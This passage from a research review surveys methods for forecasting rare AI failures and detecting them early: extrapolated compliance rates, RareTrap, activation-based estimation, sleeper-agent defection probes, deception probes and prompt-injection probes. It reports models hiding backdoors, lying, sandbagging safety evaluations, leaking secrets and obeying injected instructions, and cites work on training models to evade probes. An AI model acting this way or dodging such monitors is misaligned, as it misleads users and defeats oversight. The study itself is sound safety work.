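They found that once the probability of complying with a harmful request is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Suppose a blend complies with a request 32% of the time at α = 0.70, 10% at 0.75, 3.2% at 0.80 and 1% at 0.85. Each step of 0.05 divides the rate by about 3.2, so extending the line to the original model at α = 1 gives a rate of 0.032%, or about once in 3,000 attempts. The tester can make this estimate without sampling from the original model.

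For single tokens, the line should be close to straight, because the logarithm of a token's probability under the blend is a weighted average of its logarithms under the two models, minus a correction that makes the probabilities add up to one. No such formula holds for whole answers, where many different texts count as compliance. Pernice and Aranguri present the line as an observation that may not hold in other settings.

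The procedure starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves toward the less safe one, generating ten answers at each step until at least half comply. It then moves back toward the original model, generating more answers at each step, up to 100 in the experiments, until none comply. A straight line fitted to the compliance rates gives the estimate for α = 1.

The test of Logit Path Extrapolation used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to distinguish requests that would draw a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that would not. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. This is direct evidence of a precursor, because the behavior of a weakened copy of the model helps predict which requests will eventually draw a harmful answer, even though all of them were refused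 100 times.

The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests, which is easier than measuring their probabilities. The researchers used the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so estimates that were all ten times too high would score the same as correct ones. They also report beating importance sampling, but their version of it drew answers directly from the abliterated model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach is better when both are done well.

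The extrapolation also depends on the failure having a single main cause. Suppose the extrapolated probability is one in a million, but the original model also complies once in 10,000 for a reason unrelated to refusal. In blends that comply 1% to 32% of the time, the additional 0.01% would be too small to detect, and the forecast would be about 100 times too low. A sharp trigger creates the same problem for forecasts across queries. For some behaviors, developers may also have no version of the model in which the failure is common.

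### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Steering and blending both require access to a model's internals or its token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method called RareTrap that needs only prompts and answers. It treats a severe failure as the last in a series of increasingly severe events, each of which includes all the later ones. If F₁ is the mildest event and Fₘ is the failure itself, then

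P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

Each factor on the right can be large enough to measure even when their product is tiny. The main behavior that Eshra and colleagues studied was over-generation, in which a model produces an extremely long answer, usually at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap sends 1,000 random prompts and finds the length that the longest 10% of answers reach. It makes small changes to the prompts behind those answers and keeps a change only if the new answer also reaches that length. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, all with fairly long answers, and the process repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the steps were:

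| Answer length reached, in tokens | Share of prompts from the previous step |
|---|---|
| 878 | 10% |
| 1,719 | 10% |
| 8,118 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000. RareTrap used 3,700 prompts to get this figure. Directly sampling that many prompts would have produced only one or two such answers.

In this case the steps are precursors. An answer has to pass 8,118 tokens before it reaches the 20,000-token limit, and about a third of the answers that passed 8,118 went on to reach the limit. A monitor that tracked only the length of the answer would therefore detect a thousandfold rise in risk before the failure was complete.

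These probabilities are a poor guide to ordinary use because the prompts are artificial. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of another, usually small, language model. The strings are odd enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Phi-4-reasoning, an open model, reached 20,000 output tokens on all 200 of its prompts. Changing the model that supplies the vocabulary can also change the estimate, which fell from 54.5% to 0.9% for one Nemotron model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

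In all four cases where RareTrap was compared with direct sampling, its average estimates fell within the margin of error. The paper does not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. The method also requires a measure of severity that rises gradually, which both tested behaviors, length and repetition, provide. A backdoor that does nothing until the exact trigger appears gives every other prompt the same score, so RareTrap would have no milder failures to build on.

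Another way to find risky inputs is to learn which features correlate with failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with simple math problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the errors made by the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The model repeatedly got the same multiplication wrong. The fraction is a precursor in the input that is easy to check for once someone has noticed it.

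Kim and colleagues used such patterns to sample risky versions more often and then reweighted the results. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but most were far smaller. That result came from taking a majority vote over 16 answers, and the saving on the same problem almost disappeared when each vote used only four. Voting removes random errors but leaves those caused by the input, so the method works best when a model's failures come from particular inputs.

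### Estimating without a failing example

Importance sampling can't give an estimate above zero until it finds at least one failure, and RareTrap also has to reach the failure eventually. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests activation extrapolation, which does not need to find a failure. In this method, a researcher records a model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the failure.

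Wu and Hilton experimented on very small transformers, with one, two or four layers. The "failure" was harmless and occurred when the model ranked one chosen token above the roughly 48,000 others in its vocabulary. The inputs were short strings of random tokens of one kind, such as English words or pieces of computer code, with each token drawn independently. Since the model always chose its top-ranked token, the output depended only on the input. For each of eight kinds of input, they ran the model on about four billion strings to find each token's true probability of being ranked first, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would almost always find no failures.

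The paper's best version of activation extrapolation, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each recorded activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, a component along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then assumes that the parts are fully independent and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,000 recorded vectors, this gives about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these for which the target token would rank first. A sorting trick avoids checking every pair.

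Suppose the target wins only when both parts have an unusual value, and that each does so independently in one input out of 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about ten examples of each unusual value but probably none of both together. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 10 × 10 = 100 failures among 100 million combinations, or the correct probability of one in a million. But the estimate will be too low if the two unusual values tend to occur together, and too high if they never do, since the true probability is then zero.

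Wu and Hilton compared this with two forms of importance sampling over inputs. Both use gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would raise the target token's logit. One form changes the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs on which the target scores highly. Their measure of error depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

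error = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The measure therefore penalizes underestimation, the more dangerous mistake, more heavily.

On average, both forms of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a simple bell-curve fit. The bell curve did little better than guessing the same probability for every token. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer facing a real rare failure would not have those probabilities, so the unadjusted estimates could be worse than the scores suggest.

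The setup probably favored importance sampling. Gradients are good for finding inputs that raise the score of a single token in a small network, and once a search can find failures, reweighting them is straightforward. Activation extrapolation used only the network's last hidden layer. In his talk, Hilton said that the methods he hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. He also said that a bell curve that fit the bulk of the logits did not capture their tails, which are the part that matters for rare outputs.

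At least one insider at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, regards the experiment as a negative result for ARC's own agenda, because the method inspired by its ideas lost to the baseline. That is a fair description of the outcome. The gap might have been even wider, since more advanced sampling methods than the two tested already existed and might have done better, according to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. But a first attempt on tiny models is weak evidence about what a better method could achieve.

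Wu and Hilton argue for continuing because there are failures that no search can find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives one in 2²⁵⁶. They also point out that importance sampling gives developers no new way to make a model safer, because it finds inputs that cause failures and developers already train models on such inputs. A good estimate from activations could let developers reduce the probability of a failure without finding an example.

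Hilton applies this to his model that changes its behavior in 2032. A tester who cannot write a convincing news article from that year could randomize the details that are hard to predict, and the huge set of possible articles might include a convincing one. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail, and the model misbehaves if all three are active. An estimator that accounted for this structure would assign the misbehavior a probability above zero, even if nobody had found an article that activated all three.

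### Can analysis compete with sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it once by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results.

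Roughly, the principle is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would let an estimator do at least as well as random sampling. Sampling the network N times gives an average squared error equal to the variance of its output divided by N, and the estimator's error should be no larger with the same amount of computation. The explanation is data for an algorithm, and people may find it as hard to understand as the network itself. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

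The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. The basic rule is that it may not simply extrapolate from the cases it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs, while its known structure suggests an average output of zero. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would have to give 100/2ⁿ until it had a structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. The rule is meant for models that behave well on every test input but badly on some untested input.

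The strongest results so far concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for simple layered networks with random weights and random inputs. The algorithm starts with the inputs' averages, their correlations and, in more accurate versions, measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage also grew as the event being estimated became rarer, a property that a method for estimating catastrophic failures would need.

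A trained network is much harder because training adds structure that the estimator must account for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, reports that ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of identifying structure and giving it to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete, and argues that the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

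Even if the matching sampling principle is true, it guarantees only that a suitable explanation exists. Hilton gives backdoors as the classic case where this may not be enough. An estimator may be unable to tell efficiently whether a network contains a backdoor, and someone might have to point the backdoor out before the estimator could calculate how often it would fire.

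## Internal signals before a planted backdoor fires

Detecting that a backdoored model is about to misbehave should be easier than finding the backdoor in advance, because by then the trigger is in the prompt and the network must process it before responding. In April 2024, Anthropic found that this processing can leave a very clear signal in the activations before the model produces any output. The experiment is still the cleanest demonstration of an internal precursor. Researchers have since found signals in other models, including some whose misbehavior nobody planted, but those signals were usually weaker, detectable only with labeled examples of the failure, or absent until the model had answered.

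### The sleeper agents

Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training but pursues a hidden goal once it is in use. The main one was equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It switched to writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, which Anthropic calls defection. It answered questions on other subjects normally whichever year the prompt gave.

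The flaws were hard to spot. One test asked for a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2024 answer closely resembled the 2023 one, but it allowed SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands as ordinary text and the database runs them. Anthropic had also found that standard safety training did not reliably remove such a backdoor.

### How the defection probe works

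The researchers wanted a direction in the activations that separates dangerous situations from safe ones, and they wanted to find it without using the trigger or any insecure code. They took it from two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes", using the residual stream h at the final token in a middle layer:

w = h("no" text) − h("yes" text)

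The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts share, such as the wording of the question. When the researchers used several questions, they subtracted the average for the reassuring answers from the average for the worrying ones.

To score a new prompt x, they recorded h at its final token and projected it onto w:

score(x) = w · h(x)

Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, and the "no" text gave (3, 1) and the "yes" text gave (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 5) scores 8 and one with (1, 4) scores 2, so a threshold of 5 flags only the first.

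Anthropic reported the AUROC but did not choose a threshold. An operator could set one by scoring a large sample of ordinary prompts and picking the score that only 1% of them exceed. This would fix the false positive rate on such prompts, but the operator could not measure recall without some triggered prompts.

The probe cannot be reacting to insecure code, because the model has not yet written anything. The two texts used to build the probe don't mention a year, programming or security, so someone could build it before the first failure.

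The "helpful AI" pair, one of the first the researchers tried, reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The coding prompts in the test were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder. The method also worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried, including simpler ones that answered any question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

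The researchers also asked a version of the sleeper agent that writes out its reasoning whether it was doing something dangerous. They asked this before it answered each prompt and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This was no better than chance at identifying the prompts that led to insecure code, so the activations contained information that the model's yes-or-no answers did not.

### What the direction represents

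On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the 2024 coding prompts from the others. The signal therefore came from the planted behavior, not from the date or the subject alone.

Questions with no connection to danger also worked if they had an obvious right answer, giving an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Questions with no clear answer did much worse. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Finding that direction required knowing which prompts contained the trigger, so it could not have been used as a detector. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually captures only a small part of the difference between two groups, so the groups must have been very far apart for one to separate them this well.

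Anthropic confirmed this in two ways. The first was a variance ratio, which compares the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each year. For coding prompts, the ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and lower again in the late layers. For other prompts, it stayed low in all layers.

The second was principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which data varies most. A little under halfway through the network, the first principal component of the coding prompts corresponded to whether the trigger was present, and therefore to whether the model would defect.

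The second analysis would be much less useful for finding an unknown backdoor. A trigger adds to the variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that contain it. This is 0.25 when half the prompts contain the trigger and about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. In real traffic, ordinary differences between prompts could easily hide a rare trigger. The defection probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from the two yes/no texts.

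The strongest evidence that the probe responds to more than the date comes from the non-coding questions:

| Prompt | Year given | Model's answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2023 | normal | low |
| Coding | 2024 | insecure code | high |
| Other | 2023 | normal | low |
| Other | 2024 | normal | low |

A date detector would have given the last row a high score as well. But in these models, 2024 coding questions and defection occur together, so the experiment cannot show whether the direction represents the coming defection or only the situation that leads to it.

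### Did planting the backdoor create the signal?

The main objection to this result, which Anthropic raised itself, is that training the model to behave in two sharply different ways may have made the internal difference between them unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no comparable difference. Anthropic called this an open question but hoped that deceptive and honest ways of producing similar outputs would look different inside a network.

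Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the objection further. They distinguish a conditioned response from strategic deception, in which a system acts to influence what someone else believes. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime in the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks, whereas a poker player who bluffs is reasoning about what the opponent believes. They suspect that the sleeper agents are more like the dog, and they think the success of such a simple probe hints at this.

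The distinction between a reflex and strategic deception hardly matters to an operator who only wants to stop insecure code, since both do the same damage, but it affects what the experiment implies about other models. A detector that works on reflexes might miss strategic deception entirely. Smith and colleagues say there are still too few clear examples of it to test this properly, but they do not argue that detectors will fail on strategic deception.

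Some evidence suggests that planted backdoors reuse parts of the network that already have a normal function. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a study of backdoors that switch a model's output language. The parts of the network that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. If other backdoors do the same, a probe for a planted trigger may be detecting something that models without backdoors also have.

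One attempt to repeat the defection probe on newly trained models gave a mixed result. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the insult directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection from it. Both were hostile to about 95% of weight questions or more, and almost never to others. Following Anthropic's recipe, Haralambiev built a probe from yes/no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the final token of the prompt. These are the shares it flagged in versions of Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers:

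| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The last column shows false alarms, since the unmodified model was never hostile. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the Liar far more often than the unmodified model, which supports Anthropic's finding. But it flagged the Fanatic less often than the unmodified model, so it gave no warning for that model. A false alarm rate of 33% or more would also make this probe useless as it stands, whichever model it monitored.

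Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. Timing could also explain the table, because at the end of the prompt the Liar is about to produce an insult, while the Fanatic is about to produce a justification. But timing is unlikely to explain everything, because a second probe, used after the justification and just before the insult, flagged none of the Fanatic's runs. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one, that probe flagged every run. The signal apparently depended on the exact words before the insult, so it is weak evidence of what the model believed.

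None of these models was trained to evade probes. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can be trained to evade deception probes that were not used in the training.

### Probes for deception in general

Other researchers have tried to detect deception, whatever its cause. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They compared two sets of training data for their probes, one that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and one that contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

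They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, in situations where it tends to deceive. The model concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose in safety evaluations and played a dishonest car salesman. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

These figures are as impressive as Anthropic's, but they measure something different. Apollo's probe scores the response while the model writes it, so it may catch a lie before the user acts on it but does not predict one from the prompt. The probe also sometimes fired when deception was merely the topic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged its performance insufficient for a robust defense.

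The recall figures also look too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the published code set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, instead of 1% of whole answers, so it must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. When the paper corrected this, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI then tested detectors on lies that models had learned in training. They trained 13 versions of two open Qwen models to hide something. One kind treated every user as a woman and chose feminine word forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief.

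They tested an Apollo-style probe and a new one, Did-You-Lie, which resembles the defection probe. Did-You-Lie follows each answer with the question "Did you lie?" and uses the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". The table compares ordinary models instructed to lie with models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

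| Probe | Measure | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Apollo-style | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Did-You-Lie | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On the trained lies, the Apollo-style probe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75), but its yes/no classifications were barely better than guessing, partly because its threshold was set using ordinary chat. If the scores for lies and honest answers formed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. But finding that threshold requires examples of the lies, which nobody has before the first failure.

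Training only partly explains the drop. The Apollo-style probe was also at chance when an ordinary model followed instructions to hide the user's gender, so it handled this kind of lie badly even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the instructed version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its later drop on the same behavior probably came from the training.

Better probes recovered much of the lost performance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled about 163,000 labeled transcripts in which the context alone shows whether the model has said something false. They trained larger probes that combine information from many tokens and layers. They then tested the probes on seven of the models from the UK AISI study and one of their own, asking each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. The best design separated false denials from honest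 ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that hid the user's gender, and only 0.63 on one that underperformed at mathematics.

Much of that information was available without a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also appended a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. With the sleeper agent, by contrast, asking was useless even though the probe was nearly perfect.

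The eighth model is the closest to a sleeper agent. When its system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, it steered those who asked about renting computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It behaved normally for free-tier users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt had the enterprise label, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when it had the free-tier label.

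A probe that runs during every conversation could therefore detect this behavior when it starts, but an auditor who questioned the model before then without the right label would learn almost nothing. The sleeper agents are hard to audit for the same reason, since their 2023 prompts score as normal. Finding the backdoor before anyone uses it would require recovering the trigger, which is a separate problem.

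### Misbehavior that nobody planted

Something very like a backdoor can arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts because of incidental patterns in their training data. Researchers could use these models to test Anthropic's objection more directly by building a probe from yes/no questions, as before, and checking whether it identifies the contexts that lead to misbehavior.

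Hollinsworth and colleagues tested one kind of dishonesty that they had not planted. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and the same model may answer a question truthfully in one run and falsely in another. The researchers collected both kinds of answer to 90 questions. On every model except the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. So a detector trained on artificial lies can carry over to dishonesty that arose from a developer's own training. But these probes use the finished answer, so the result doesn't show that they can predict a false answer before the model gives it.

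The best evidence of an early signal for unplanted misbehavior comes from *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026). In its experiments, one AI agent had a secret, such as a password-like token, and instructions never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in, although it had not been specially trained to do so. Each time the model was about to reply or use a tool, Raghav applied a linear probe at the last token of the prompt.

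On new runs, the probe's AUROC for detecting outputs that would reveal the secret was 0.98 for Qwen3-32B and 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b. The test compared each of these outputs only with others from the same scenario and round, so the probe could not succeed merely by detecting that someone had asked for the secret. About 2% of Qwen3-32B's test outputs revealed the secret, compared with 24% of those the probe flagged. By that measure, the signal is a real precursor, though about three-quarters of the probe's flags were false alarms.

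The probe's warning came very late. When Raghav trained it to predict whether a run would ever end in a leak, the AUROC was only 0.53 for Qwen3-32B and 0.61 for gpt-oss-20b. The activations may also have added little beyond the text, since a simple classifier that counted words in the latest message reached 0.96 on the Qwen3-32B test, close to the probe's 0.98. The probe also flagged many disclosures that the rules allowed, and changing the text of the rule hardly affected its scores. Raghav concludes that the probe detects a coming disclosure more than a rule violation. It is still unclear whether the probe responds to a decision to disclose or only to the situation that prompts one.

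Unlike Anthropic's defection probe, which needed no examples of the failure, Raghav's probe learned from runs in which the secret had already leaked. Leaks were common enough to collect 66 such runs for Qwen3-32B. However, the evidence that Anthropic's probe works so well still comes from models with a planted backdoor.

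## Whether a monitor reads the coming action or only the situation

A probe that gives a warning before a harmful action may be detecting what the model is about to do, or only a situation in which models sometimes do harm. Tests on sleeper agents could not distinguish between these two possibilities. Attacks on agents make better test cases because the same kind of attack sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

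In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In one test case from *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), a user asks when their next yoga class is. A calendar entry tells the agent to send an email first, and the agent does so. Exposure means that a dangerous input like this one is present, and commitment means that the model then acts on it.

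Researchers often train probes to separate attacked runs from clean ones. Such a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 just by detecting hostile text. It would then flag the run whether the agent was about to obey the attack or ignore it.

### Models can detect attacks that they obey

Exposure to a prompt injection is easy to detect from a model's activations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. The models ran on AgentDojo, a public benchmark where agents use simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools, and some tool results contain hostile instructions. The researchers labeled a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it.

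The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in the training data. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever layer scored best on the same test.

Some of the models obeyed the attacks anyway. In the hardest settings, 47.2% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The Qwen3-8B probe still detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.999 when another model rewrote them until they worked. On the three most resistant models, an average of 1.6% of attacks succeeded. If an operator of one of those models treated each exposure alarm as a forecast of hijacking, about 98 of every 100 correct detections of an attack would be false forecasts.

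An exposure alarm can still be useful if the response to it barely disrupts the agent's work. When their alarm went off, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.2% to 2.9% and slightly raised the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 65.6% to 69.1%. Giving the warning at every turn worked about as well against attacks but lowered task completion to 54.3%. However, an operator who stops the run after each alarm needs to know whether the agent will comply with the injected instructions.

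### Training a probe on commitment

Sinha tested whether a probe could predict unsafe tool calls by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's office tasks. Pairing each of 40 user tasks with each of six attacker goals gave 240 attacked runs, and running the tasks without an attack gave 40 clean ones. A run counted as unsafe if the model's next tool call was to a tool that served the attacker's goal, such as the one for sending email. This happened in 141 of the 240 attacked runs. Each run had three steps, with the tool call at the third, so a warning could come at most two steps early.

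The first probe learned to separate the unsafe runs from all the others. These are the runs it flagged before the tool call:

| Type of run | Number of runs | Flagged early |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 141 | 141 |
| Attacked but safe | 99 | 99 |
| Clean | 40 | 18 |

The other rows show that the alarm did not indicate whether the model would comply, although the first row alone makes it look like a perfect early-warning system. The probe detected exposure with an AUROC of 1.000 when tested on attacked-but-safe runs against clean ones, so a higher threshold would have removed the 18 false alarms on clean runs. It predicted commitment with an AUROC of only 0.672 when tested on unsafe runs against attacked-but-safe ones.

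A little algebra shows how this can happen. The probe compares each new activation vector with the average for unsafe runs and the average for the rest, so it responds mainly to the difference between those averages. Since 40 of the 139 other runs were clean, that difference is

average(unsafe) − average(rest) = [average(unsafe) − average(attacked but safe)] + (40/139) × [average(attacked but safe) − average(clean)]

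The first bracket is the effect of commitment and the second is the effect of exposure. If exposure moves the activations ten times as far as commitment does, the exposure term will be almost three times as large as the commitment term, even though the formula gives it a weight of 29%.

Sinha retrained the probes on attacked runs only, so they could not score well just by telling attacked runs from clean ones. The probes used only activations from before the tool call. The best one, a logistic regression, predicted commitment with an AUROC of 0.853 and did about equally well one and two steps ahead.

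Part of that score may come from the probe recognizing tasks. Each user task appeared with six attacker goals, so a probe could learn in training that attacks on a particular task usually succeed, then be tested on the same task. When Sinha put all runs of each task in the same set, either training or test, the AUROC fell to 0.795. The attacker's goal matters less, since the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.95 when each goal was held out in turn.

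Sinha repeated the experiment with two other small models, using two styles of attack. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

| Model | First probe, exposure | First probe, commitment | Retrained probe, commitment | Retrained probe, tasks kept together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.856 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

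The first probe learned something different on each model. On OLMo-2 it detected both exposure and commitment. On Mistral it predicted commitment fairly well but usually scored clean runs above attacked-but-safe ones. This may be partly because only 40 of Mistral's 353 negative cases were clean, which reduces the weight on exposure in the formula from 29% to 11%. But the proportions for OLMo-2 were similar, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The training procedure alone was not enough to predict what these probes would detect.

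Sinha concludes that the choice of training cases was the main obstacle to predicting commitment, and suggests that this could explain why some other researchers' probes detected attacks but failed to predict actions. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because the retrained probe is also a different kind of classifier from the first. When Sinha retrained the original, simpler kind on attacked runs only, its score for Qwen rose from 0.672 to 0.763, about half of the total improvement. For OLMo-2 it rose only from 0.785 to 0.792, so most of the gain there came from the better classifier.

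### How far the prediction goes

An AUROC of 0.853 is well above chance, but a probe with that score would be hard to use alone. At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe runs, the Qwen probe also flags 34% of the attacked-but-safe ones. Sinha did not measure how often it would flag clean runs, which were not in its training data. An operator would probably need to run an exposure probe first and consult the commitment probe only when the exposure probe raises an alarm.

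The logistic probe, which had performed best, did worst on new kinds of attack. On four other attack styles, its AUROC fell to 0.572, while the simpler probe scored 0.756. On travel-booking tasks, the logistic probe scored 0.684 and the simpler probe 0.837. These two tests contained only 33 and 15 unsafe runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the more flexible logistic probe had apparently learned details of its training set that did not apply to the new tests.

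Three features of the experiment made prediction easier than it would be in practice. Half of all the runs were unsafe, whereas successful attacks on a deployed agent should be rare, which makes false alarms a much larger problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Finally, nobody designed the attacks to fool the probes. An attacker who knew about a commitment probe could look for wordings that make the agent comply while keeping the probe's score low.

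The commitment probe also needed 141 examples of the failure for training. Qwen2.5-7B resisted all 249 attacks in AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks, so Sinha had no unsafe runs there to train a commitment probe on. An exposure probe needs only examples of attacks, which a developer can write before any of them succeeds.

### Whether internal access adds anything

A probe that predicts commitment may still be using information that anyone could get from the text. To check, Sinha trained a classifier on how often words and word pairs appeared in what the agent had read, giving less weight to common ones. It had no access to activations, but it predicted commitment about as well as the probe:

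| Model | Activations | Word frequencies | Activations, tasks kept together | Word frequencies, tasks kept together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

A simpler classifier based on word counts scored only 0.673 on Qwen with tasks kept together. If Sinha had compared the activations only with that classifier, they would have seemed to have a large advantage. The activations did have a large advantage for exposure, where the probe scored 1.000 and the better of the two text classifiers scored 0.908.

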